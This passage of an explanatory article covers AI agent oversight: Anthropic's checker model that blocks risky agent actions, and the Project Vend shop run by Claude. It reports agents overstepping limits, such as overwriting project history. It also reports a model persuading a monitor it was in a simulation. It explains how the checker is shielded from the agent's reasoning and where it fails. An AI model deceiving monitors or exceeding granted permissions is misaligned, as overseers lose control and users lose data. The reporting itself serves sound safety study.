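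In Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, a separate AI model checks risky actions and blocks the dangerous ones. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands in the same experiment. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't use that reasoning to persuade it to allow an action. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation had no such protection. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

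An earlier version of the checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic ran much of the research on a product it sells, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The comparison nevertheless makes a strong case against asking about everything. A user who gets three requests a day, all about deletions or payments, is far more likely to read them than one who must approve every action.

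### Procedures in a shop run by AI

Written rules can work well when they tell an agent what to check. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first it lost money, gave indiscriminate discounts and sold metal cubes at a loss because staff talked it into doing so. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks in the second phase.

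Anthropic counts new procedures among the most effective changes it made to Claudius. Previously, when a customer asked for a new product, Claudius immediately named a low price and an optimistic delivery date. The new instructions made it look up both first. Prices rose and waits lengthened, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic also gave Claudius newer models, a customer-tracking system, a display of what each item had cost and better web search, so nobody can say how much the procedures contributed. The procedures also suited the job, because the same request came up often and Claudius could look up the facts it needed.

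Claudius had an enforced limit too. It could not make payments, so it had to go to a person for every purchase.

Anthropic also tried approval by another AI. It gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which also lost the shop revenue. It approved Claudius's requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash, and points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and had the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead until a member of staff told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.
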